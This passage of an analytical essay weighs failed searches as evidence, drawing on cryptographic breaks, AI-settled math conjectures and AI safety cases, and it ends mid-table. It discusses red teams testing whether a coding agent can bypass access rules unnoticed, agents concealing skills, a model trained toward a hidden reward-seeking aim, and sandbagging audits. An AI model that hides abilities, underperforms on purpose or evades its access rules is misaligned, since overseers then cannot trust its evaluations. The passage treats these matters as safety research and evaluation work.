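Even so, some schemes have failed after years of scrutiny. Cryptographers designed SIKE, a method of agreeing on secret keys, to withstand quantum computers. It relied on the difficulty of finding certain maps between elliptic curves, an idea that dated from 2011. In July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round of evaluation. Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997 to recover a key for SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Eleven years of failed attacks had little power to detect the flaw, probably because few of the attackers knew the relevant pure mathematics.

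The attack used extra information that SIKE published along with its curves. It did not solve the general problem of finding a map between two curves, and other schemes that did not publish this information remained secure. A claim like "the problem behind SIKE has resisted attack for years" would have been ambiguous, because experts had studied the general problem for longer than the easier version SIKE depended on.

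In July 2026 a stronger searcher exposed a weakness that human experts had missed in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two rounds of NIST review. HAWK relied on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic reported that one of its researchers, working with the company's model Mythos Preview, had found an attack that halved HAWK's effective key size. The model took about 60 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). HAWK's developer withdrew the scheme, although its larger versions remained impractical to break. The attack did not extend to other signature schemes in the competition or to lattice cryptography in general.

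HAWK's failure is also a reason for less confidence in other schemes that passed the same reviews. Someone who was 50% confident in a scheme, and who thought two rounds of review had a 90% chance of exposing a serious weakness, would have become 91% confident after the scheme survived them. If they now put that chance at 20%, the same reviews support only 56% confidence. A single case justifies lowering the estimate, but not by this much. Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, wrote that it would be "*astonishing* good luck" if every current cryptographic protocol survived the new AI mathematicians unharmed.

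### What Anthropic's lattice results weakened

Most of the cryptography now replacing older systems relies on lattices. In some schemes the lattice has a repeating algebraic structure, which makes keys smaller and calculations faster. NIST's standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both use such lattices, so their security depends on the structure giving little help to an attacker.

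The evidence for this assumption came largely from failed searches. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) quotes the official security analysis of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, which noted that the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice" and so treated the structured problem as if it were unstructured. This is reasonable only to the extent that people had searched well for attacks that use the structure. Schneier (2024) warned in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* that researchers had spent decades attacking lattices with ordinary computers but had done much less work on quantum attacks.

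On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack that does use the structure. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models produced the research and that the company had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, published an assessment the same day.

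The new algorithm runs in time quasipolynomial in n, the size of each structured block in the lattice. Babai's algorithm for comparing networks also runs in quasipolynomial time. Experts had expected the difficulty to grow much faster with n. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by using more blocks, and the attack's running time rises very steeply with the number of blocks. The table, which follows CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), shows how the results affect four assumptions.

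| Assumption | Effect of Anthropic's results |
|---|---|
| Certain structured lattice problems remain very hard for quantum computers as n becomes extremely large. | Weakened. The difficulty grows much more slowly than experts believed. |
| These problems are hard for quantum computers at the sizes that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. | Not weakened so far. The new attack is far slower than older ones, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. |
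| Mainstream lattice schemes are hard for ordinary computers to break. | Not weakened. Anthropic found no improvement. |
| Unstructured lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. | Somewhat strengthened. Anthropic found no better attack, and other results in the same release improve the theory. |

CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards this way. It also mentions separate, non-quantum attacks on structured lattices that build on the refutation of ETH, but these are only slightly faster than exponential.

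Whether the practical standards are at risk depends on future improvements. CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect some soon but does not know whether they will make the versions in use easier to break. Aaronson, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), thinks much may depend on whether researchers can find a more efficient way to handle additional blocks. Anthropic lowered its long-term confidence in the two standards but still ranks them among the strongest available.

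Few people thought the result was a reason to stop using lattices. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advised organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and the US National Security Agency all urged a fast move to post-quantum cryptography. The older systems are much more exposed, since a far smaller quantum computer could break them. CIRG also recommended combining schemes that depend on different mathematical assumptions, so that an attacker would have to defeat more than one.

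CIRG calls Anthropic's failure to break unstructured lattices "meaningful evidence" of their security. The strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the models' attempts were. The group therefore asked AI companies to report what they attacked, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they put into each. Without such records, outsiders hear mostly about successful attacks and can't tell whether an unbroken system withstood a serious attempt or was never attacked.

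### Red-teaming as evidence

Red-teaming an AI system is a search for counterexamples to a safety claim, so a report that a red team found no failure needs the same kind of record. To test Leaf D of the RobotCorp case, a red team would try to make the coding agent bypass its access rules without being noticed. The table lists what the team should record and why.

| What to record | Details for Leaf D | Why it matters |
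|---|---|---|
| Effort | Hours of work, computing power, and when the team made its last few discoveries | A team still finding new weaknesses on its last day would probably have found more. |
| Skill | The team's past results against similar agents, and the AI tools it used | Experts can miss flaws that lie outside their field, as they did with SIKE. |
| Access | Whether the team could retrain the agent, read its reasoning or inspect its internal activity | An agent that hides a skill in conversation may reveal it after further training. |
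| Coverage | Every method the team tried and every known method it left out | A search has no power against a route that nobody tried. |
| Detection power | The share of known flaws that the team found when it was not told about them | This gives an estimate of d. |

How much a failed attack counts as evidence also depends on when it happened. A red team in 2025 had weaker AI tools than an attacker would have in late 2026, so its failure to break a system is less informative about what that attacker could do. A company can't keep giving an old result its original weight while the system stays in use.

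How much a failed search supports a claim also depends on exactly what is claimed. A cryptographic scheme can be secure enough in practice even if an efficient attack exists, as long as nobody finds it. Likewise, RobotCorp might claim that no set of instructions would make its agent break the access rules, or only that nobody will find such instructions during the next three months. The narrower claim is easier to support, especially if the red team was more skilled and had more time than any likely attacker. But support for it depends on who the attackers will be. If the agent itself is trying to get round the rules, it may try far more approaches than the red team did, and it may know things about itself that the team doesn't.

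Red teams usually find some flaws, which the developer then repairs. A final report of "no known failures" may describe a model that failed 40 times before the last round of repairs, so reviewers need those 40 results too. If the repairs removed a cause that the failures shared and a new team then found nothing, this is fairly good evidence. If the developer only blocked 40 phrases and the same team repeated its old attacks, the final result is almost worthless.

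### Measuring detection power with planted flaws

The most direct way to estimate d is to plant flaws and count how many the searchers find. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue the hidden aim of doing whatever it believed would earn high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. They also taught it about supposed flaws in these graders, such as giving recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, and the model added chocolate to recipes even where it did not belong.

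Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it. Three of them discovered the aim using several methods, including studying the model's internal activity, probing its behaviour and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could converse with the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed to discover the aim.

If d is 3/4, a failed investigation by a similar team would raise a 50% belief that a model has no such aim to 80%. But with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 19% to 99%, which would put the belief anywhere from 55% to 99%. The difference in the teams' access is probably more informative than their average success rate. A developer whose auditors can only converse with its model has little basis for using the success rate of teams that could do much more.

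*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes another exercise, with a less encouraging result. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell these from the ordinary ones. Training the models on correct answers revealed the hidden abilities, but it sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had deliberately underperformed.

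False alarms also change the formula. If a search raises an alarm with probability f even when the claim is true, the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is

**(1 − f) / (1 − d)**

With d = 0.9 and no false alarms, the ratio is 10. If half of all sound systems set off a false alarm, the ratio falls to 5, and a clean result raises a 50% belief to 83% instead of 91%. If the search flags sound and unsound systems equally often, the ratio is 1 and a clean result is not evidence either way. A developer therefore also needs to run the search on some models without planted flaws to measure the false-alarm rate.

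A measured d applies only to flaws that are about as hard to find as the planted ones. Szablewski and colleagues found that the same harmless quirk could be easy or hard to detect depending on how a model had acquired it. Participants in an auditing exercise also have reason to expect a flaw, and may search harder than they would in routine work. For both reasons, the detection power against a real hidden aim could be well below the power measured on a planted one.

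Developers can also estimate detection power from real flaws by having two teams search separately. Suppose the first team finds ten ways to make RobotCorp's agent break its rules, the second finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If its eight discoveries are also 40% of all the flaws, there are 20 in total. The teams have found 14 between them, which leaves six. This estimate assumes the teams' discoveries are independent. But both teams are likely to find the easiest flaws, so the overlap overstates their detection power, and more than six flaws probably remain.

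The same methods work for people who search a safety case for defeaters. RobotCorp could delete ten known defeaters from its list and ask new reviewers to look for gaps. If the reviewers found seven of the ten, they would probably find about 70% of other defeaters of similar difficulty. RobotCorp would learn little from this estimate about kinds of doubt that nobody at the company had considered, as was once true of the agent's influence over employees. Eliminative argumentation, which builds confidence by removing defeaters one at a time, particularly needs such estimates because a weak search also produces a short list of doubts.

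## How mathematicians' beliefs fared when the answers came in

Between May and December 2026, AI models settled several famous problems that mathematicians had held opinions about for decades. Comparing those opinions with the answers gives a rough test of the evidence the opinions were based on.

The test needs a record of what experts believed before they knew the answer. Gowers made one in 2023, when he gave the Riemann hypothesis at least a 90% chance of being true. In about 2024 William Gasarch, a complexity theorist, wrote down why he thought certain computing problems had no faster algorithms. He published this in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), after AI had found faster algorithms for some of those problems.

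There is less evidence of what mathematicians believed about other problems, and much of it was written after the answers came in. An opinion piece in The American Bazaar describes what most mathematicians had assumed about the unit distance conjecture. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts the history of the Jacobian conjecture. Huiberts describes opinion among specialists in optimization in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, and Andreas Maier describes opinion among specialists in matrix multiplication in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). For the invariant subspace problem, the clearest evidence of an expert's view is an argument Per Enflo posted in 2023 for what proved to be the wrong answer.

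| Statement | Main evidence beforehand | Experts' confidence | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Accurate predictions about primes and zeros; trillions of checked zeros; proved analogues | At least 90% (Gowers, 2023), though Odlyzko was agnostic | True |
| Unit distance conjecture: n points in a plane have barely more than n pairs exactly one unit apart | Nobody had found a much better arrangement since 1946 | Most assumed it was true (The American Bazaar, 2026) | False |
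| Jacobian conjecture: polynomial maps that scale all small volumes equally are reversible | Proofs of restricted cases; checks in two dimensions | No recorded odds; Stephen Smale listed it as a major problem in 1998 (Monash Lens) | False |
| 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) take about n² and n³ steps | Decades without a substantially faster algorithm | "Widely believed" (Gasarch, about 2024) | False: the exponents fall to 1.9992 and 2.9995 |
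| The exponent of matrix multiplication is 2 | Steady improvement from 3 to about 2.37; no known barrier above 2 | Many expected it (Maier, 2026) | False: it is 9/4 |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture: short paths of edges join the corners of any polyhedron | Proofs of weaker limits; but a stricter version was false | **Divided.** Most would not bet either way (Huiberts, 2026) | False |
| Every bounded operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace | True for many kinds of operator; but false in some other spaces | **Divided.** Enflo argued for it in 2023 | False |

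### What the answers look like

The unit distance problem is to place n points so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each inner point has four neighbours at that distance. Paul Erdős saw in 1946 that a finer grid does better. If one unit equals √65 grid steps, each inner point has 16 such neighbours, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Some larger numbers give even more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better than such grids, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

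On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced arrangements that break this limit. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and that people substantially improved the result within weeks.

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that move each point of a space to a new position according to polynomial formulas. Suppose a map changes every tiny volume by the same factor, and the factor isn't zero, so it flattens nothing. According to the conjecture, another polynomial map then reverses it, which means that no two points can end up in the same place. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample that Anthropic's model Claude Fable had found. 观察者网's *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026) prints the formulas, which send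 the point (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R). With u short for 1 + xy, they simplify to:

P = u³z + uy²(3u + 1)

Q = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)

R = x(2 − 3xy − x²z)

This map doubles every tiny volume and turns it into its mirror image. Yet it sends (0, 2, −16), (1, −1, 5) and (−1, 2, 8) all to (0, 2, 0), as anyone can confirm with a few minutes of arithmetic. Its polynomials have degree at most 7. Mathematicians had checked the conjecture up to degree 100, but only in two dimensions. Those checks were correct, but they gave no evidence that the conjecture failed in three dimensions.

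The other refuted statements mostly concern the speed of computation. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives faster ways to find three numbers that add up to zero (3SUM) and the shortest route between every two points in a network (APSP). Both rely on an algorithm Claude had discovered. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how quickly the work of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers grows with n. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries.

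The outcomes are more certain than the beliefs. Proof-checking software has confirmed results for five of the seven rows. The Jacobian counterexample is easy to check by hand, and *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Hulick, 2026) reports that the unit distance result is correct. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) noted that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result certified by the proof checker Lean, but several uncertified results had failed. The longer lists of AI results are less dependable. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers it released in October because of a misplaced minus sign.

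### Which kinds of evidence did badly

Beliefs based on failed searches have the worst record. The beliefs about unit distances, 3SUM and APSP rested mainly on nobody having found a better arrangement or algorithm. So did belief in the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which AI refuted in October. The belief that the matrix exponent is 2 also rested partly on a failed search, in this case for an obstacle that would keep the exponent above 2.

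Some of these searches had come close. Alman and Vassilevska Williams built their method on an algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. They had already tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. Vassilevska Williams had been convinced since 2019 that a group of related conjectures was false, and had taught students an approach to refuting them much like the one that eventually worked. A month after the first refutations of ETH appeared, Cook (2026) described a simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The years of failure were therefore weak evidence that no successful approach existed, because people had stopped searching too early.

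Belief in a conjecture can weaken the search for counterexamples. The American Bazaar argues that most mathematicians assumed Erdős was right about unit distances, so they tried to prove his conjecture and seldom looked for a better arrangement of points. If so, the lack of counterexamples was partly a result of the belief it was supposed to support. Gowers points out that for some problems, looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample hardly differ, because a good way to find a proof is to try to build a counterexample and see what goes wrong. For others, he says, this approach gets nowhere. How much a failed search counts therefore depends on the kind of problem and on whether people were trying to prove the conjecture or refute it.

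Connections between problems also made researchers overconfident. 3SUM and APSP can both be translated into a third task, All-Edges Sparse Triangle, which is to decide for each link in a network whether it belongs to a triangle. A fast enough algorithm for this task would speed up both of the others, so many specialists came to regard it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. Someone who gave the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses independent 5% chances of being false would have put the chance of both being false, and so of the third task being easy, at no more than 1 in 400. But a single algorithm for a version of the third task refuted both hypotheses. Because they could fail together, they should have counted as little more than one reason to think the task was hard.

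Gasarch had noticed a weakness in the case for the 3SUM hypothesis. His main reason for believing P ≠ NP was that a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, which he found more convincing than the long record of failed attempts. For 3SUM he had no comparable theorem, only 15 to 20 equivalent problems and his own opinion. He regretted this, but still believed the hypothesis. His ranking of the two cases has held up so far, since only the 3SUM hypothesis has been disproved.

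Evidence from analogy was mixed, which may explain why experts were divided on two of the problems. The original Hirsch conjecture set a limit of n − d on the number of edges needed to get from one corner to another of a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions. Francisco Santos refuted it in 2010 with a polyhedron that needed about 5% more. This was only weak evidence that the polynomial version was also false, because a polynomial limit could easily absorb an extra 5%. Enflo and Charles Read had built operators without invariant subspaces, but in spaces other than Hilbert spaces. In both cases, the refutation of a related conjecture turned out to be a better guide than the proofs of special cases. The Riemann hypothesis is an exception, because it is true even though the Davenport–Heilbronn function, which resembles the zeta function, has zeros off the critical line.

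### Whether accurate predictions were a better guide

We might expect beliefs that rest on accurate numerical predictions to hold up better than beliefs that rest on nobody having found a counterexample or an algorithm. A precise prediction could have turned out wrong in many ways, whereas a search can find nothing because people looked in the wrong place.

The Riemann hypothesis is the best example in favour of this idea. As Aaronson describes it, the hypothesis is that the number of primes up to n stays close to what a random model predicts, with an error never much larger than √n. There are 455,052,511 primes up to 10 billion, and the usual estimate is only about 3,100 too high. If the primes were random, chance alone would typically move the count by around 21,000. The model also made correct predictions about twin primes and Goldbach pairs, and random matrices predicted how the zeros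 of the zeta function are spaced. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that the proof also covers the generalised hypothesis. This matters because mathematicians had used the generalised version as a reason for believing the original.

One success is weak evidence, however, and the Riemann hypothesis also had nearly every other kind of support. Nobody can tell from the outcome whether the predictions, the checked zeros or the proved analogues were the reliable evidence.

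Several other beliefs also turned out to be right, though there is no record of precise predictions. In July an OpenAI model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that in any network with no bridge (a link whose removal would disconnect part of it), some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice. The sunflower conjecture, which concerns how large a family of sets can be before several of them must overlap in the same way, was proved in November. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on … linear programming*, recalls trying to settle the sunflower conjecture in an online collaboration a decade earlier. VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, also turned out to be true.

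Suppose most experts expected all three to be true, though no poll confirms this. Then, leaving out the two problems on which experts were divided and counting 3SUM and APSP as one, four of the nine beliefs were right and five were wrong. Only the belief in the Riemann hypothesis rested heavily on precise predictions. A belief picked at random from the nine would be right 44% of the time, so the success of this one is very weak evidence that predictions are the better guide.

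An exact numerical match has also misled people. The networks that arise from 3SUM and APSP have n points with about √n links each, so they have roughly m = n^1.5 links in total. Even with the fastest conceivable matrix multiplication, the best known way to find their triangles took about m^(4/3) = n² steps, the same as brute force. Two very different methods thus seemed to meet the same barrier, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams recall that it seemed plausible that no technique could do better. The match at 7/8 for 3-SAT is similar but stronger, because Håstad's theorem supports one side of it. Still, the failure of the triangle barrier is a reason to give agreement between known methods somewhat less weight.

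The difference between the two kinds of match may be more useful than the original hypothesis. The random model of the primes predicted numbers that people could check afterwards, and those predictions could have been wrong. The triangle barrier summarised what existing methods could do, and its only new testable prediction was that people would continue to fail.

### Selection effects

The refuted conjectures in the table far outnumber the one that was proved, but this does not mean mathematicians are usually wrong, because counterexamples and algorithms may be easier for AI to find than proofs. The Jacobian counterexample fits in a social media post, whereas the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines.

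Let t be the share of believed conjectures that are true, a the chance that AI proves a true one, and b the chance that it refutes a false one. The share of settled conjectures that turn out to be true is then

**ta / (ta + (1 − t)b)**

If experts are right 80% of the time, and AI can prove 10% of the true conjectures but refute 50% of the false ones, only 44% of the settled conjectures will be true. Someone who looked only at the settled ones would conclude that the experts did worse than chance.

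The order of events fits this explanation. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, describes five well-known conjectures that AI settled between May and July 2026, four by refuting them and one by proving it. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) also treats counterexamples as one of the two main kinds of AI results at that stage. The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, the sunflower conjecture and VP ≠ VNP came in November, when companies had stronger models. This is a small sample, but it suggests that the early results made expert opinion look worse than it was.

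Judging mathematicians' record also requires knowing how many beliefs they held. If they held 100 comparable beliefs and were right about 95, AI could refute five even though their judgement was excellent. Nobody has counted the beliefs, and the total would depend on which conjectures are famous enough to include.

Companies also choose which problems to attempt and which results to announce. Alberto quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said in August that the company had tried other major problems without success. A list of those problems would be useful evidence, just as records of failed attacks would be in cryptography. OpenAI's October release, which Quanta Magazine says contains 377 claimed proofs, is a broader sample than the results that made headlines. It would test expert judgement much better if anyone had asked experts beforehand for their odds on those problems.

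The lack of such records creates a further bias. After a refutation, people tend to describe the earlier view as a firm consensus because that makes a better story, or to recall private doubts they never wrote down. Gasarch's document avoids the second problem because he wrote it two years earlier and left his mistaken opinions in. But he decided to publish it only after the results were known, so even this record is not a random sample.

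### Polls, bets and markets

The best-known polls of expert opinion on an open problem are Gasarch's surveys on P versus NP. The share of respondents who expected P ≠ NP was 61% in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. The problem is still open, so nobody can yet check the answers. The figures measure how many people hold a belief, not how strongly. If all respondents were 88% sure of P ≠ NP, 100% of them would say they expected it. The rise from 61% to 88% may not reflect new evidence, because different people replied each time and fewer of them may have been willing to say they didn't know.

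Bets and prediction markets usually concern whether someone will settle a problem by a certain date. The price then combines two judgements:

**P(proved by the date) = P(true) × P(someone finds a proof in time, if it is true)**

Suppose a trader is 90% sure of the Riemann hypothesis and thinks a true statement has a 10% chance of being proved within a given period. The trader would pay 9 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the hypothesis is proved in that period. The price would be low mainly because a proof is unlikely to come in time, not because the trader doubts the hypothesis. A second contract on a disproof would help only if traders knew how much easier it is to find a counterexample than a proof.

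Some forecasts about timing turned out badly. Aaronson recalls that at a dinner on the evening before the announcement, someone suggested that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. One of his readers had bet another a penny that somebody would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027, and won with more than a year to spare. These stories are evidence about how well people foresaw AI's progress, not about how well mathematicians judge whether a conjecture is true.

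Even a proper forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's reliability when there is only one. Gowers's 90% for the Riemann hypothesis was a good call, but someone who was right only 70% of the time when claiming 90% would probably have got it right too. The likelihood ratio favoring a reliable forecaster over the overconfident one is only 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3. Distinguishing them with odds of 20 to 1 would take about 26 independent forecasts at 90%, and no mathematician is known to have recorded that many.

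### What mathematicians have said about their intuition

Gasarch introduced his old document by saying it was dated "but that's the point". 新智元's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) reports that Sébastien Bubeck, a computer scientist at OpenAI, called the refutation of ETH the biggest surprise he had seen in 20 years. Aaronson asked how much longer anything people now take for granted would last.

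Others thought the refutations reflected less badly on their field's judgement than it seemed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams wrote, "The hypotheses were made to be tested," and called the outcome a success for their field. The translations between problems, which people had used to argue that many tasks were hard, now extend one new algorithm to all of them. This is a fair defence of the research programme, since the translations are theorems and remain true. It is a weaker defence of people's confidence in the hypotheses, which had made the translations look like evidence of hardness.

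Huiberts, who felt it was inevitable that AI would reach the big problems in optimization, draws a different lesson from the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Specialists who worried about the conjecture had been studying a model that left out part of what makes practical software work. The conjecture mattered largely because the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimization problems, moves from corner to corner of a polyhedron. If the paths can be very long, the textbook version of the method can't always be fast. Practical software differs by slightly altering the problem as it works, and Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that a version of the method that does this runs in polynomial time.

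According to Alberto, the mathematician Terence Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that Claude had found the Jacobian counterexample by brute force. If Tao was right, earlier mathematicians failed because they lacked an idea, not just computing power, and a larger computer search of the old kind might still have failed.

### What carries over to safety claims

Much of the evidence in AI safety cases resembles the kind that fared worst in mathematics, the failure to find a counterexample. A claim that no instructions will make an agent break its rules rests largely on people having failed to find such instructions. Able mathematicians worked on the unit distance conjecture for 80 years before it was disproved. A red team may have a few weeks with a new model, and its members may share a background and a set of tools, so it would be odd to trust their failed search more than the mathematicians'.

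The comparison needs adjusting, however, because the mathematicians' claims were much stronger. A single exception among infinitely many cases refutes a conjecture, while a safety case usually needs only a claim about what is likely to happen in a particular setting over a limited period. Some beliefs that proved false in 2026 would have been good enough for that purpose.

The clearest example is 3SUM, where the new algorithm takes about n^1.9992 steps instead of n². That is faster by a factor of n^0.0008, which saves less than 2% for a billion numbers. To halve the time, n would have to be 2¹²⁵⁰, or about 10³⁷⁶, far more numbers than any computer could store. These figures ignore the algorithm's fixed overheads, which probably make it slower than the textbook method at every practical size. A system that was safe as long as nobody could solve 3SUM twice as fast would therefore have stayed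 safe, even though it relied on a false hypothesis. The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is similarly remote from practice. Huiberts, relying on an AI model's reading of the proof, gives the dimension of the smallest polyhedron it constructs as 10 to the power 10¹⁹.

Nobody could count on failures being so mild. The formulas that refuted the Jacobian conjecture fit on three lines. A developer can protect a safety argument by building a margin into the claim. Suppose RobotCorp claims that no sequence of instructions can make its agent bypass the access rules. One success by a red team would refute this, even if it took 5,000 hours of expert work. If the company claimed instead that an attacker would need at least 1,000 hours, the same discovery would not refute it. The weaker claim is useful only if likely attackers have less than 1,000 hours and the successful instructions stay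 secret.

A margin can also shrink after the first refutation. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that the exponent of matrix multiplication is below 3, but he lowered the bound only to about 2.81. Others lowered it to 2.372 and OpenAI to 2.25. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the drop from 3 to 2.25 reduces the number of steps from a trillion to a billion, again ignoring overheads. Strassen's result gave people a reason to keep looking because it showed that 3 was not a barrier. If a red team breaks RobotCorp's rules after 5,000 hours, the next team will start with its methods and may need only 500.

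## Combining the evidence into confidence in the whole case

A safety case needs many claims to be true at once, so small doubts about the leaf claims can add up to a large doubt about the top claim. Engineers have devised several methods for calculating this overall doubt, and these can give very different answers from the same evidence.

### How doubt accumulates

Suppose a top claim depends on ten leaf claims, and reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is

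**0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60**

Without independence, the reviewers can say only that the probability lies between 50% and 95%. It is lowest if no two claims ever fail together, because the ten doubts of 5% then add up to 50%. It is highest if the claims all fail together or not at all. Whatever the connections between the claims,

**confidence in all the claims ≥ 100% − the sum of the doubts**

To guarantee 95% for the top claim by this rule, the reviewers would need to be 99.5% confident in each of the ten leaves.

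This arithmetic puts thorough developers at a disadvantage. In the RobotCorp case, the writers realised they had overlooked the agent's possible influence over employees. Adding a claim about that influence would make the case more honest but lower its calculated confidence. Calculated confidence is therefore a poor way to compare two safety cases unless they go into similar detail.

Doubt about a safety case also adds to the risk that a company should expect from its system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, express this as

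**overall risk = P × (risk if the case is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if the case is wrong)**

where P is the confidence in the case. Suppose RobotCorp is 95% confident that the risk is 1 in 10,000, and thinks it would be 1 in 100 if the case were wrong. The overall risk is then about 6 in 10,000, and most of it comes from the 5% doubt. Calculations like this support the view of Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, in *Confidence*, that a proper risk assessment needs a numerical confidence in the claim. But someone has to estimate how dangerous the system would be if the case were wrong. Bloomfield (2024) uses an upper limit for this figure, which is easier to find for a reactor's shutdown software than for an AI agent.

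### When a second line of argument helps

A developer can reduce doubt about a claim by supporting it in more than one way, which engineers call a multi-legged argument. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes how the safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant used two legs to support a claim about its protection software. A British defence standard suggested using a logical proof as one leg and statistical evidence as the other.

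If two lines of argument each leave 10% doubt and are independent, both fail with probability 10% × 10%, which is 1%. Bloomfield and Littlewood think such independence is unlikely in practice. Suppose half of each line's doubt comes from one assumption that both lines share. The assumption has a 5% chance of being false, in which case both lines fail. If it is true, each line still has a 5.3% chance of failing for its own reasons, since 5% + 95% × 5.3% is about 10%. The chance that both fail is therefore

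**5% + 95% × 5.3% × 5.3% ≈ 5.3%**

A third line of evidence that relied on the same assumption could not reduce the doubt below 5%, but an independent one with 10% doubt would reduce it to about 0.5%.

To support Leaf D, the claim that its agent lacks the skill to get round its access rules unnoticed, RobotCorp might cite stealth tests that the agent failed and an unsuccessful red team. Both kinds of evidence depend on the agent not having hidden its skill. A better second line of evidence would be to train the agent on successful examples of stealth and then test it again, because it is harder to keep a skill hidden during further training.

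Even large and varied groups of experts can share a mistake. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of physicists' measurements of constants such as the speed of light. For more than a century, physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of their measurements, although they worked in different places and checked one another's results. In principle, though, two lines of evidence can be stronger together than two independent lines would be, if a developer knows the weaknesses of one and designs the other to avoid them.

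### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging safety cases. It starts with a structured argument, the evidence for each leaf claim and a list of possible defeaters. Assessors check that every step between claims is deductive and that the evidence for each leaf is strong enough to treat the leaf as true. They then look for defeaters, and must refute each one or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. The main output is a judgment on whether any credible new information could still change the decision. Assessors may add a numerical confidence, but only after the case has passed these checks.

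Assessors make non-deductive judgements mainly at the leaves of the argument, where they use confirmation measures, such as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, to judge how much the evidence contributed. Other measures use the difference between confidence before and after the evidence, or the logarithm of their ratio. Suppose tests raise confidence in one leaf claim from 90% to 95%, and in another from 20% to 75%. The first claim ends up more probable, but the evidence for it has a likelihood ratio of only 2.1, compared with 12 for the second.

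Barrett, Fox and colleagues, who tried the method on an AI safety case, also explain how it measures the value of a second piece of evidence:

**P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)**

As in Pólya's rule, a second piece of evidence adds most if it would have been surprising given the first piece alone. Suppose a first round of tests leaves reviewers 60% confident in a claim, and the claim, if true, guarantees a clean second round. If they were already 95% sure the second round would be clean, because it repeats the same tests, a clean result raises their confidence only to 63%. If they had given a clean result a 70% chance, their confidence rises to 86%. The method does not specify how strong the evidence must be before assessors may treat a leaf claim as true, so two careful teams could reach different verdicts.

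For the numerical stage, Bloomfield and Rushby originally proposed multiplying the confidences or adding the doubts. They no longer recommend either method for general use, because both give very low figures for large cases and depend little on how the argument works. In the 2025 version, the formula depends on how the lower claims support the claim above. The table applies their formulas to three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

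| How the three claims support the one above | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
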